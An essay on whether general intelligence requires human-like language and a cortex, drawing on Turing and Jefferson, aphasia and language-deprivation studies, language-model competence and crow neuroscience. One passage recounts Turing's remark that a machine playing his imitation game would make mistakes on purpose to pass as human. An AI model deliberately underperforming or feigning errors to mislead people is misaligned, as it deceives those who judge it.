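# Does General Intelligence Require Human-like Language from a Cortex-like Substrate? The Argument from Biological Analogy

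## The argument, its parts and the reply

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can hold a conversation, write computer code and pass professional exams. People disagree about whether this amounts to human-like intelligence, and part of the disagreement is about where the language comes from. Unlike human speakers, language models have no cortex and did not grow up among other speakers. The *origin objection* is the claim that AI language, because of how it came about, does not count as human-like cognition, or at least is no evidence of it. Opponents apply a *functional criterion*, under which a system has a mental capacity if it can do what the capacity consists in doing, whatever it is made of and wherever it came from.

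The origin objection usually rests on an *argument from biological analogy*, an inference that a system has or lacks intelligence because it is like or unlike the human brain. Such arguments are about as old as the electronic computer. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made one against the machines of his day in *The mind of mechanical man* (1949), and the mathematician Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an essay on the vocabulary of AI, contains a modern version: "They do not think; they compute."

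### Brains, models and four questions

The cortex is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In humans it is a few millimetres thick and heavily folded. Most of it is neocortex, which anatomists divide into six layers based on the cells they contain and where those cells send their connections. Certain frontal and temporal areas, on the left side in most people, respond selectively to language, and neuroscientists call them the language network.

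A language model is an artificial neural network (many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength) that has learned to predict text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers make one. They cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network compute a probability for every possible next token given the tokens before it: P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁). After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" the highest probability. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the prediction error on a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting model continues text well but follows instructions badly, so developers train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked, until it tends to give the sort of answer people prefer.

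Since about 2024, developers have commonly added training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known results or code that has to pass tests. The model produces its own attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This complicates the common picture of a language model as a pure imitator of human text, because the training rewards a correct proof even if no person would have written it that way.

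We can ask about at least four different properties of such a system. *General intelligence* is strong performance across many kinds of task, with humans as the standard example. *Understanding* is a grasp of what the words or the task are about, though philosophers dispute whether it is anything more than using the words well enough for long enough. *Consciousness* is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system. *Moral status* belongs to a being whose interests count for their own sake. Many philosophers tie it to the capacity to suffer and give intelligence little or no part in it. An argument can be strong about one of these properties and irrelevant to another, since a chess program, for example, can play well whether or not it is conscious.

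### Three requirements and two readings

Someone who holds that a language model cannot be intelligent as people are, because it has no cortex and never learned to talk as children do, is making three claims at once:

- the language requirement: general intelligence needs language;
- the production requirement: the language must come about as human language does, both in how the speaker learns it and in how the speaker produces it;
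- the substrate requirement: the *substrate*, meaning the physical material and structure in which the capacity is realised, must be like a cortex.

These requirements are independent. One can think that intelligence needs language and accept that a silicon system could have it, or think that it needs a cortex and attribute it to an ape without language. They also call for different evidence. A person who reasons well after losing language would count against only the language requirement, and a clever animal with no layered cortex would count against only the substrate requirement. Taken alone, the language requirement helps the case for machine intelligence, because fluent language is the thing machines most obviously have. An objector who wants to exclude them has to rely on the production or substrate requirement.

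The word "because" is also ambiguous. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, separates the question of what intelligence is from the question of how to detect it, and the origin objection can answer either. On the *constitutive reading*, the right origin or material is part of what intelligence is, as being struck by the state mint is part of what makes a coin genuine. On the *evidential reading*, origin is separate from intelligence, but the wrong origin makes behaviour weaker evidence of intelligence.

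A little probability makes the difference plain. Let G be the hypothesis that a system has general intelligence and B the behaviour it shows. For a system of a given origin,

odds of G after seeing B = odds of G before × P(B | G) / P(B | not G).

An oral exam with invented numbers illustrates the evidential objection. A candidate who knows the subject passes 90% of the time and one who doesn't passes 1% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds of knowledge by 90. But if the candidate saw the questions and model answers the night before, and an ignorant candidate who had seen them would pass 80% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.125 and is therefore very weak evidence of knowledge. The evidential objector thinks a language model is like the candidate who saw the answers, because it was trained on a large share of everything people have written. The constitutive objector holds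 that the probability of G, given the model's origin, is zero from the start, so no performance can raise it.

The evidential reading is much more reasonable, since it at least allows for an answer. Millière and Buckner grant the worry behind it, which is that test questions leak into training text and that models that do well on a benchmark sometimes fail when someone rewords the task. Researchers can address this by controlling what a model sees in training. In one experiment they report, by Ahuja and colleagues (2025), models trained only on sentences whose subject and verb were side by side still made the verb agree with its subject in new sentences where many words separated the two. Millière and Buckner also warn against the "redescription fallacy", which is to reason that because a model was trained to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. Only tests of the finished system,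 not facts about how it was trained, can establish what it can do.

### The missing premise

Written out, the argument from biological analogy goes like this:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. Humans have features F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ (a six-layered cortex, a childhood spent learning to talk, a body, hormones and so on).
3. This system lacks one of these features, F*ₖ*.
4. So this system lacks general intelligence.

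The conclusion doesn't follow, because premises 1 to 3 could all be true of a system that has general intelligence by some other means. The argument also needs a premise that F*ₖ* is relevant to general intelligence. The constitutive reading requires a strong version, that nothing has general intelligence without F*ₖ*. The evidential reading requires only that, among systems that behave like this one, those without F*ₖ* are less likely to have general intelligence.

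Studying healthy human adults will not supply that premise. They have a cortex, a childhood, hormones and a liver, so they cannot show which of these intelligence requires. Showing that takes cases in which some of these features are present and others are missing. The analogy has the same gap when it is used the other way, to infer intelligence from likeness. Turing noted that people attached importance to computers and nervous systems both being electrical. He pointed out that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a computer designed in the nineteenth century but never finished, was to run on wheels and cards, and concluded that the electrical similarity was superficial.

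The stock example is a parallel argument about flight: birds fly and have feathers and flapping wings, an airliner has neither, so an airliner doesn't fly. The argument fails because feathers and flapping are one way of getting lift, and a fixed wing with an engine is another. Rapaport adds that "fly" once named what birds and insects do and now also covers what aircraft do, and that "think" may be changing in the same way. "Computer" has already changed, since it used to mean a person who did calculations. But usage is a poor guide to capacities, since English speakers say that aircraft fly but not that submarines swim, and nothing about submarines explains the difference.

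The example helps the objector more than people who cite it tend to admit. Some features of birds are relevant to flight. A bird cannot fly without wings or something that does their job, and a cortex might turn out to be like a wing rather than a feather. We can tell which features matter for flight because we have a theory of lift, but we have no comparable theory of intelligence. The objection also depends on whether the claim is about general intelligence or human-like intelligence. An airliner flies, but it cannot perch on a twig or get its energy from seeds, and someone interested in *bird-like* flight would be right to say so. Similarly, a language model could have general intelligence and still be a bad model of human thought.

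### Jefferson and Turing

Jefferson, who worked at the University of Manchester, as Turing did, gave his lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons of England on 9 June 1949. The passages quoted in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) include all three requirements. Jefferson held that we need words for conceptual thinking, and he placed the leap from the highest animal to man in the speech areas of the brain's dominant hemisphere. On production, he would not put a machine on a level with the brain until it could produce a sonnet or a concerto out of "thoughts and emotions felt", not by a lucky arrangement of symbols, and knew that it had written it.

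The two men argued about this in person that autumn, at a seminar in Manchester's philosophy department. According to its minutes, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Jefferson accepted that breathing was mechanical but not that the mind was. The mathematician Max Newman thought logic could not settle the question and that people would have to work on it experimentally.

Turing's paper replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges messages by teleprinter with a human and a machine, without seeing or hearing either, and has to tell which is which. The teleprinter keeps bodies out of the contest, because Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Turing thus supplies the missing premise by treating skin, voice and material as irrelevant and what the player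 can do in conversation as relevant. This is a sensible assumption, but the game does not prove it.

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, concludes that the demand for language came from Turing's critics and that Turing conceded it to them. Turing had been content with chess. In a 1948 report, which Gonçalves quotes, he called the learning of languages the most impressive field for a machine, "since it is the most human of these activities", but set it aside because it depended too much on sense organs and movement. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because one can specify its rules, and Jefferson made speech the mark of human intelligence.

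Jefferson, however, had demanded both a sonnet and the right cause behind it. Turing accepted the first demand and rejected the second.

Turing gave two reasons for rejecting Jefferson's objection. First, if only felt thoughts count, then we could be sure that a machine thinks only by being that machine, and the same would apply to other people. In practice, we adopt the "polite convention that everyone thinks". Second, we can find out whether someone has merely learned something by rote by questioning them. Turing imagined an examiner asking a sonnet-writing machine why it had compared someone to a summer's day, and whether a winter's day would do. The machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner brings up Christmas, it answers that a winter's day means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could sustain such answers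 "an easy contrivance".

The questioning is a good reply to the evidential reading because, like the oral exam, it uses questions nobody could have prepared for. The charge of solipsism is weaker. Jefferson could have answered that he credits other people with thoughts because they have brains like his and came by their words as he did, and that neither reason applies to the machine. Mays (1952) argued roughly this in *Can machines think?*. He wrote that if a machine printed "I feel toothache", we would not give the words the significance they have from a person, and might suppose there was a gramophone record inside.

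Mays's example is well chosen because it shows the limits of the biological analogy. We can trust a report of toothache only as far as we have reason to think there is an ache behind it, and likeness to ourselves is one of the few reasons we have. But anyone can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it. So the analogy is a serious argument about consciousness but a much weaker one about general intelligence. Turing partly conceded this when he accepted that there was a mystery about consciousness and denied only that one had to solve it before answering his own question.

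Turing also saw that his game was unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would be exposed at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does" and so fail the game. Turing called this objection a very strong one, but answered that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. His answer treats success as a sign of thinking but allows that a machine that fails may also think. In a letter of about June 1951 to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves prints, he wrote that building a machine would never produce a man and that the result would "just be another species of the thinking genus."

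### One task, many machines

Philosophers later called Turing's view of material *multiple realisability*, the thesis that the same mental capacity can exist in different substrates. Hilary Putnam argued for it in the 1960s using the example of pain. An octopus and a human can presumably both be in pain, though their nervous systems are very different, so pain is unlikely to be identical with any one kind of brain state.

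For computation, the thesis is close to a mathematical result. Any digital computer with enough storage can do what any other can, though perhaps not as fast, which is why Turing could treat Babbage's mechanical engine and Manchester's electronic computer as equivalent. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* uses Babbage's engine for the opposite purpose, suggesting that we would regard a program's output differently if we could see wheels producing it. No doubt we would, but that is a fact about us, and Turing had already observed that people think poorly of any method once they have heard it described.

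The thesis does not imply that every material will do, or that any particular machine has succeeded. "Speed apart" is also a large exception. Turing put Babbage's engine at about a hundred times slower than the Manchester computer, and a mind that took a century to answer could hardly hold a conversation. Extending the thesis from computers to brains requires the further assumption that a computer can reproduce whatever the cortex contributes to intelligence. Rapaport points out that there is no generally accepted argument against this assumption for cognition, though he leaves conscious experience as a possible exception.

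In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which two systems can be alike: the task a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. He remarked that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

For example, in one of Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. At the level of the task, the right answer is 105721 for any adder. At the level of the algorithm, a schoolchild works in columns from the right and carries, while an electronic computer typically adds in binary. At the level of implementation, the child uses neurons and the computer uses circuits, and Babbage's wheels would also work. The functional criterion concerns the task, so two systems can both meet it while differing in algorithm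 and implementation. The substrate requirement concerns the implementation, and the production requirement, so far as it is about how a speaker forms sentences, concerns the algorithm.

Behaviour sometimes reveals the algorithm too. The witness in Turing's example pauses for about thirty seconds and answers an addition problem with 105621, which is wrong by one hundred. Adding in columns and forgetting to carry from the tens to the hundreds produces this error, so it looks like the work of a person with a pencil. But Turing says later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose.

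## People with global aphasia: reasoning after language is lost

If general intelligence needs language, people who lose their language should also lose their ability to reason. Researchers can test this by studying people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. In global aphasia, the most severe form, a person can barely speak or write and understands few sentences. It usually follows a stroke in the territory of the left middle cerebral artery, which supplies the areas around the Sylvian fissure, a long groove on the side of the brain. These areas contain much of the language network as well as regions that serve other abilities, and a large stroke commonly damages some of those regions too. The most informative patients are therefore the unusual ones who lost most of their language but kept many of their other abilities.

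### Three men who could still calculate

In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested S.A., S.O. and P.R., three men in their fifties who had lived with left-hemisphere damage for at least three years. An infection had caused S.A.'s damage, and strokes had caused the damage in the other two. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skills, but he was the weakest of the three at multiplication and division.

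One of the language tests used reversible sentences. The patient heard or read "The man killed the lion" and chose between two pictures, one with a dead lion and one with a dead man. The three main words fit both pictures, so the patient had to use the grammar to work out who died. Similarly, the arithmetic test included both 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, which contain the same numbers and differ only in which is subtracted from which.

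| Test (maximum score) | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken words to pictures (66; guessing gives 16.5) | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Naming pictures aloud (60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spoken reversible sentences (100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written reversible sentences (100; guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Addition (20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Multiplication (20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
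| Division (20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Subtraction with either number first (40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Problems with brackets (64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

None of the men did better than guessing on the reversible sentences, yet all three could subtract either number in a pair from the other. They also solved problems with brackets, such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2), where someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. No patient made this mistake more than four times, so most of their wrong answers had some other cause. In another task, they had to keep finding larger numbers below a limit. S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, then 2.997 and 2.999, and then went back to adding digits.

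The men were probably not doing the sums by silently reciting number words. When S.O. had to label a set of counters, he wrote the correct numeral every time but the correct number word only 14% of the time.

Varley and colleagues saw two possible explanations for the results. Mathematics may have its own system for handling structure, separate from grammar, or a single system may serve both, and the damage disconnected words from it but not numerals. Adams (2020) goes further in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, taking such patients as evidence for Jerry Fodor's theory that people think in an inner code distinct from any spoken language. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, argues that language itself creates thoughts and serves "primarily" for communicating with oneself. The evidence from these patients doesn't settle which view is right. But anyone who defends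 the language requirement by appealing to an inner code has changed the requirement. A code that survives the loss of speech and comprehension is different from the language that people speak and chatbots print, so an objection to how chatbots acquired their words does not apply to that code.

### Beliefs, causes and who did what to whom

Arithmetic is a narrow kind of reasoning, but Varley also studied how people with aphasia reason about other minds. In a false-belief test, the patient sees that a familiar container holds something unexpected and has to work out what a newcomer would expect to find in it. Children usually pass at about four. One theory is that they first need the grammar of clauses such as "she thinks that it is full". Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 that a patient who had lost grammar could still pass, and they reported a second case in 2001.

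*Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient with severely impaired grammar* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2006) describes a third patient, PH, who had trouble with those same clauses. PH still scored almost perfectly on false-belief tests, including a nonverbal one that required working out what one person thinks another person thinks.

There is less quantitative evidence on causal reasoning. *Science without grammar* (Varley, 2002) asks whether a person needs language to form, test and revise hypotheses, as scientists do. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024), a review of the field, lists causal and scientific reasoning among the abilities that some people with severe aphasia keep.

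Years after the arithmetic study, Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021), in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, tested S.A. and P.R. again. The men, by then 68 and 70, looked at line drawings of events, such as a policeman arresting a criminal or a criminal arresting a policeman, and judged whether each was plausible. They did nearly as well as healthy people of their age, but were severely impaired when they had to match sentences to the same drawings. So they could still tell who was doing what to whom in a drawing, even though they could not get this from a sentence.

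### How much language had they lost?

These patients are few, and most people with global aphasia do worse. According to *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, global aphasia was consistently associated with the most severe problems with numbers in earlier series of patients.

Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, give the best evidence that reasoning does suffer. They tested 60 people who had had a left-hemisphere stroke, 37 with aphasia and 23 without. On a test of arranging pictures into a story, the group with aphasia averaged 35% and the group without it averaged 61%. The two groups did about equally well at matching faces, which takes little reasoning.

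Eighty-one such patients, 46 of them with aphasia, took a card-sorting test. They had to work out the sorting rule from being told only "correct" or "incorrect", and the examiner kept changing the rule without warning. Patients with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the 6 rounds, compared with 4.4 for the others. Those who understood speech better also sorted better (a correlation of 0.46), and the seven patients with the type of aphasia that most impairs comprehension completed at most one round each.

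Varley's patients had lost grammar but still understood most single words, as their scores of about 60 out of 66 show, and they may have kept some inner speech. Baldo and colleagues think this is why those men did so much better. In their view, it would be fairer to test people with chronic Wernicke's aphasia, who understand little language and cannot produce meaningful language even silently.

The cases of S.A., S.O. and P.R. show that a person can calculate without usable grammar, but not what someone with no words at all could do. One clear case of a person reasoning well without language would refute the claim that reasoning requires it. The correlation in the group results is weaker evidence, because one stroke can damage two neighbouring systems. Baldo and colleagues corrected for the size of the damage but not for its location, and they accept that language and reasoning might depend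 on distinct but overlapping networks. They also found a possible exception, a person with Wernicke's aphasia who scored 70% on the picture stories. They call that score moderately impaired, but it is higher than the average for the patients without aphasia.

They conclude that language "facilitates" reasoning, not that reasoning is impossible without it. Experiments on healthy people support this. Participants often do worse on a reasoning task while repeating nonsense syllables, which keeps inner speech busy, but tapping a rhythm disturbs them much less.

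Studies of diseases that slowly destroy language disagree in a similar way. *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* reports that 14 people with one such disease did worse than healthy people on wordless false-belief videos, and that their ability to repeat sentences best predicted their scores. This is evidence against treating Varley and Apperly's patients as typical. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, a review, describes 14 people with another progressive aphasia whose problems with numbers remained after the researchers accounted for their language problems, so language loss did not seem to fully explain why they could not calculate.

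### The language network at rest

Brain imaging can test the same question in healthy people. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Researchers find each volunteer's language network by comparing brain responses to sentences and to pronounceable nonsense. They then measure the same areas while the volunteer does a different task.

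Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that the language network is largely "silent" during arithmetic, formal logic, demanding memory tasks, thinking about other people's minds and even reading computer code. Most of these tasks engage the *multiple demand network*, a set of areas that respond to many kinds of difficult tasks, while thinking about other minds engages a separate network. Some of these areas lie close to the language areas, which would explain why strokes often impair both language and reasoning.

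Benn and colleagues (2023), in *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, found much the same for sorting objects by a single feature, such as picking out all the yellow things. This was a good test because, according to one theory, people need the label "yellow" to ignore the objects' other features. Some patients with severe difficulty finding words had trouble with such sorting, but others did not. The researchers suspect that the trouble came from damage to brain areas responsible for cognitive control.

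The 2024 review oversimplifies slightly, however, when it cites Ivanova and colleagues to include judging events among the tasks that do not activate the language network. Ivanova and colleagues scanned 24 healthy volunteers and analysed the scans of 21, in whom the network responded robustly to drawings of events, though less than to sentences. S.A. and P.R. could judge the same drawings despite severe damage to that network, so the activity was evidently not necessary. Imaging and patient studies are therefore more convincing together than either is alone. For the same reason, comparisons of language models with recordings from this network bear more on how people process language than on how they reason.

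Neither method shows that the rest of the brain would have developed the same way without language. A language area that shows little activity while you do a sum may still have helped you learn arithmetic.

### People who met language late

The strongest reply to the aphasia studies is that S.A., S.O. and P.R. had spent decades talking, reading and listening before they lost language. Varley and colleagues accept that number words may help children acquire numerical concepts, and that grammar may serve as a template for other systems with a similar structure. They claim only that someone who has already learned mathematics can continue to do it without language. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) makes the general point that separate mechanisms in the adult brain do not show that language and thought developed separately.

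To test this, we would need people who never learned a language. The nearest cases are deaf people who were first exposed to one late. Some deaf children of hearing parents spend years with almost no language, because they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs. Baldo and colleagues describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was born deaf in a rural area and first received hearing aids and language lessons at 32. Until then, she communicated by pointing, gesture and mime. She did household chores and looked after younger siblings. After the lessons began, she learned many words but very little grammar, and said things like "They are buy the grapes."

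When tested between the ages of 32 and 41, Chelsea was average or better at jigsaw-like puzzles, copying patterns with blocks and spotting what was missing from a picture. She always scored in the impaired range when arranging pictures into a story. On a set of visual puzzles, she solved all the items that required completing a pattern but only 20% of those that required seeing how several figures were related. Her parents and two sisters scored normally on these tests, although her mother had left school after the sixth grade.

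This is striking but hard to interpret, because Chelsea had no schooling until she was 32. Baldo and colleagues answer that poor schooling should have lowered all her scores. But it may have lowered some more than others, since puzzles about abstract relations look much more like schoolwork than jigsaws do. Someone who grows up without language also misses most of what other people could have told them, and it is difficult to separate the effects of the two.

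Fedorenko and colleagues emphasise that, despite harm to many aspects of their cognition, people deprived of language can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and causes, and come to know a great deal about the world.

In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) emphasise the harm of lacking language. They cite studies in which deaf children without a conventional sign language struggled to reason about other minds and about space, and in which people without number words struggled to represent exact quantities even though they lived in a numerate culture. The two groups of researchers disagree less than they seem to, because one is mostly describing what people can do without language and the other how much harder it is for them.

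Lupyan and colleagues also explain why learning a language might build general abilities. A vocabulary is a large stock of ready-made abstractions. Hardly anyone could invent exact number words, but a child picks them up along with the rest of the language and can then think about "nine" without picturing nine things. Thousands of other words also condense distinctions that earlier speakers found useful. Learning the language therefore gives a person a compressed model of the world that no individual could have built alone.

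They apply the same argument to machines. A network that has to predict text about recipes, feelings and scientific findings can reduce its errors by learning something about how those things work, because their structure shaped the text. On this account, that is why language turned out to be such good training data for systems with wide-ranging abilities. They predict that a network trained only on nonlinguistic data could match the intelligence of other animals but would struggle to draw analogies, understand other minds in a sophisticated way, or learn, as humans can, skills unrelated to survival. Systematically comparing such networks with ones trained on language would test this prediction directly.

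Lupyan and colleagues do not regard the imaging results as an obstacle. Skills often become specialised with practice, and one system can shape another while remaining separate from it. For instance, hearing a word can make people see an object they would otherwise miss, even though vision is not a linguistic process.

I think the two bodies of evidence are consistent if we distinguish using language from having learned it. Adults can do a good deal of reasoning without using language, and certainly without usable grammar. Having learned a language may still be necessary for the full range of human reasoning, particularly about exact numbers and abstract relations, but the evidence for this comes from a few people who were deprived of much more than language.

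### Fluency is one thing, reasoning another

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, used the brain's separation of language and thought to assess chatbots. They distinguished *formal competence*, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from *functional competence*, the ability to understand and use language in the world. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) explains that formal competence covers sounds, word forms, sentence structure and word meanings, while functional competence may draw on non-linguistic abilities. Advising someone in perfect grammar to carry soup in a sieve is a functional mistake, while "The keys is on the table" is a formal one.

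The distinction is evidence against treating fluency as proof of thought. Fedorenko and colleagues point to people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, who have intellectual disabilities but nearly typical language. According to *From thought to language*, people with Wernicke's aphasia can speak fluently and grammatically while conveying little meaning, often without noticing. A chatbot's good prose is similarly weak evidence that it can reason.

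But the distinction also counts against the origin objection. If S.A. could reason but couldn't produce a sentence, then producing sentences the way humans do can hardly be what makes reasoning possible. Anyone who denies that a model reasons has to show that it fails at reasoning tasks.

In 2023, Mahowald and colleagues could point to such failures. They judged models surprisingly good at formal competence and "spotty" at functional tasks. Two years later, Lupyan and colleagues said that models can do both, and gave medical diagnosis as an example of a functional task. They also argued that abilities can have separate mechanisms without being independent. Models develop specialised circuits for tasks such as making a verb agree with its noun, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that their ability to diagnose patients is independent of language.

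Models may depend on using language more than people do. Lupyan and colleagues note that models do better on many tasks, though not all, when they produce internal language, comparable to inner speech, before answering. S.A., by contrast, could work out a division that he could not have put into a sentence.

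## Crows and cultured neurons: is a cortex required?

S.A., one of the men who could calculate without usable grammar, presumably did his sums with what was left of his cortex, so his case doesn't show whether intelligence needs one. For that, we have to look at animals that behave intelligently with a different kind of forebrain, and birds are the best-studied example. We can also ask whether a cortex is enough by looking at what cortical tissue does by itself. Researchers have grown cortical neurons in dishes and connected them to a video game.

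### A forebrain without layers

Every vertebrate embryo has a region in the upper forebrain called the pallium. In mammals, its top part grows into the neocortex, whose layers have different functions. Layer IV receives signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Layers II and III combine signals and pass them between areas, and layers V and VI send the results out. Columns of connected cells run at right angles to the layers, and the same wiring repeats across the neocortex.

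A bird's pallium consists mostly of clumps of neurons. Most anatomists accept that the bulge on top, called the Wulst or hyperpallium, is the counterpart of at least part of the neocortex. The larger part underneath is called the *dorsal ventricular ridge* (DVR), and anatomists have argued for decades about what, if anything, it corresponds to in mammals. The *nidopallium caudolaterale* (NCL), an area towards the back of the DVR, does much of what the prefrontal cortex does in primates, including holding things in mind and choosing what to do next.

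Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that neuroanatomists a century ago saw nothing like a neocortex in birds and suggested that much of what birds do is reflex, with little learning or decision-making. This was an argument from biological analogy like the one set out at the start, and it lacked the same premise, because nobody had shown that learning and deciding need layered brain tissue.

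### Crows that plan

New Caledonian crows make tools in the wild. They had already solved metatool problems, in which an animal needs one tool to get another, but a crow that can see everything at once might simply react to each object in turn. *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* describes an experiment that put each stage out of sight of the others. In one condition, the crow had to use a stick to pull a stone from a tube, then use the stone to release food from a platform. It also had to ignore a second stick in another tube, which was useless for getting the food. The other condition reversed the roles of stick and stone. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of bird cognition, concludes from this work that the crows can plan up to three steps ahead, and calls it the first conclusive evidence that birds represent tool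 problems mentally.

A second experiment, in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, added a delay. Each crow watched someone set up a device, later chose an object, and could only then use it on the device. The tools included stones and a hook-shaped stick that worked a feeding machine. Nobody has seen wild crows from this population use either, so an inherited routine alone doesn't explain their behavior. Four of the nine crows passed the initial training. Three of those four changed their choice depending on which device they had seen, which rules out a simple preference for one tool.

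The researchers admit that three birds is a small sample. That matters less here because the question is whether a brain without a layered cortex can do this at all, and a few clear cases would settle that. It is harder to establish what the crows were thinking. They had learned in the aviary which tool worked with which device, so they might have made the same choices by remembering the device and the tool they had learned to link with it. The metatool experiment is less open to this explanation, since a crow there had to find a tool it could not see and ignore another that it had reason to want.

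Evidence from other members of the crow family is mixed. Western scrub-jays stored food in places where they expected to get no breakfast, but according to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, the result did not replicate in Canada jays.

Recordings from single neurons connect such abilities to the unlayered part of the brain. In *A neuronal correlate for time interval estimation in the crow's telencephalon*, Johnston, Kirschhock and Nieder (2025) trained two carrion crows to wait at least 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds, depending on a visual cue, before responding for a reward. Many neurons in the NCL responded most strongly for one particular duration, and the activity of the whole group predicted how long a crow intended to wait, regardless of what the cue looked like. *Cell-type specific pallial circuits shape categorical tuning responses in the crow telencephalon* notes that other NCL neurons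 respond to the number of items in a set. Durations and numbers are abstract in the sense that matters here, because neither is tied to a particular appearance.

### Small brains with many neurons

Crows manage this with brains that weigh a few grams, partly because their neurons are packed very tightly. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted neurons with a method called the isotropic fractionator. They ground brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, stained the nuclei, counted those in a small measured drop and scaled up. A second stain identified the nuclei that came from neurons. Parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. In parrots and the crow family, an unusually large share of these neurons is in the pallium. Vanderbilt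 University's *Study gives new meaning to the term 'bird brain'* (2016) reports from the same research that a macaw, with a brain the size of a walnut, has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque, with a brain the size of a lemon.

Where a bird's neurons are may matter as well as how many it has. In *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022) examined four birds from each of six species. Each side of an ostrich's forebrain weighs 8.2 grams and has 282 million neurons. In carrion crows, hooded crows and rooks, each side weighs about 2.5 grams and has over 350 million neurons, while pigeons and chickens have fewer than 100 million per side. Only the rooks had significantly more than the ostriches. But in the associative areas, which combine information instead of receiving it directly from the senses, the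 crows and rooks had twice as many neurons as the other birds, including ostriches. Ostriches are not known for being clever, so this fits the idea that intelligence depends on associative neurons. However, this is a correlation across six species, and crows differ from ostriches in many other ways.

If the idea is right, the relevant feature of a forebrain is how many neurons it can use to combine information, and the layers of a mammal's cortex are one way of arranging those neurons.

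### Did evolution build the same circuit twice?

Someone who thinks a cortex is necessary can answer that birds have an equivalent structure. The neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found in the 1960s that connections in the birds' dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) resemble those of the neocortex. He concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited these connections from a common ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago.

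Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020), in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, gave this answer its best support. They passed polarised light through slices of pigeon brain to see which way the nerve fibres ran, then used tracers, chemicals that travel along the fibres, to map connections in pigeons and barn owls. In the Wulst and in the parts of the DVR that handle sight, hearing and touch, the fibres formed a grid much like the layers and columns of the neocortex, and the same small circuit repeated throughout. They thought that an ancient circuit had probably survived, with modifications, in both birds and mammals.

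However, the grid is found only in the sensory areas. In the associative and motor areas, Stacho and colleagues found a patchwork of fibres running in various directions. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*, a later review, also describes the cortical organisation as visible only in the sensory pallium. The NCL, which tracks durations and numbers, lacks this organisation, so it is not the part of the bird brain most like a cortex in structure.

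Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 then tested whether the sensory circuits have a common origin. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo et al., 2025) compared chicks, mice and geckos. All three have a circuit in which one group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, a second combines them and a third sends them out of the pallium. To find out when each group forms, the researchers labeled newly formed cells in embryos. In the chick's DVR, the receiving neurons form first. In the mouse, other neurons form before the receiving neurons, and the combining neurons form last. The two circuits also grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium, and the part that produces the chick's DVR mostly produces the amygdala and smell-related areas in mammals.

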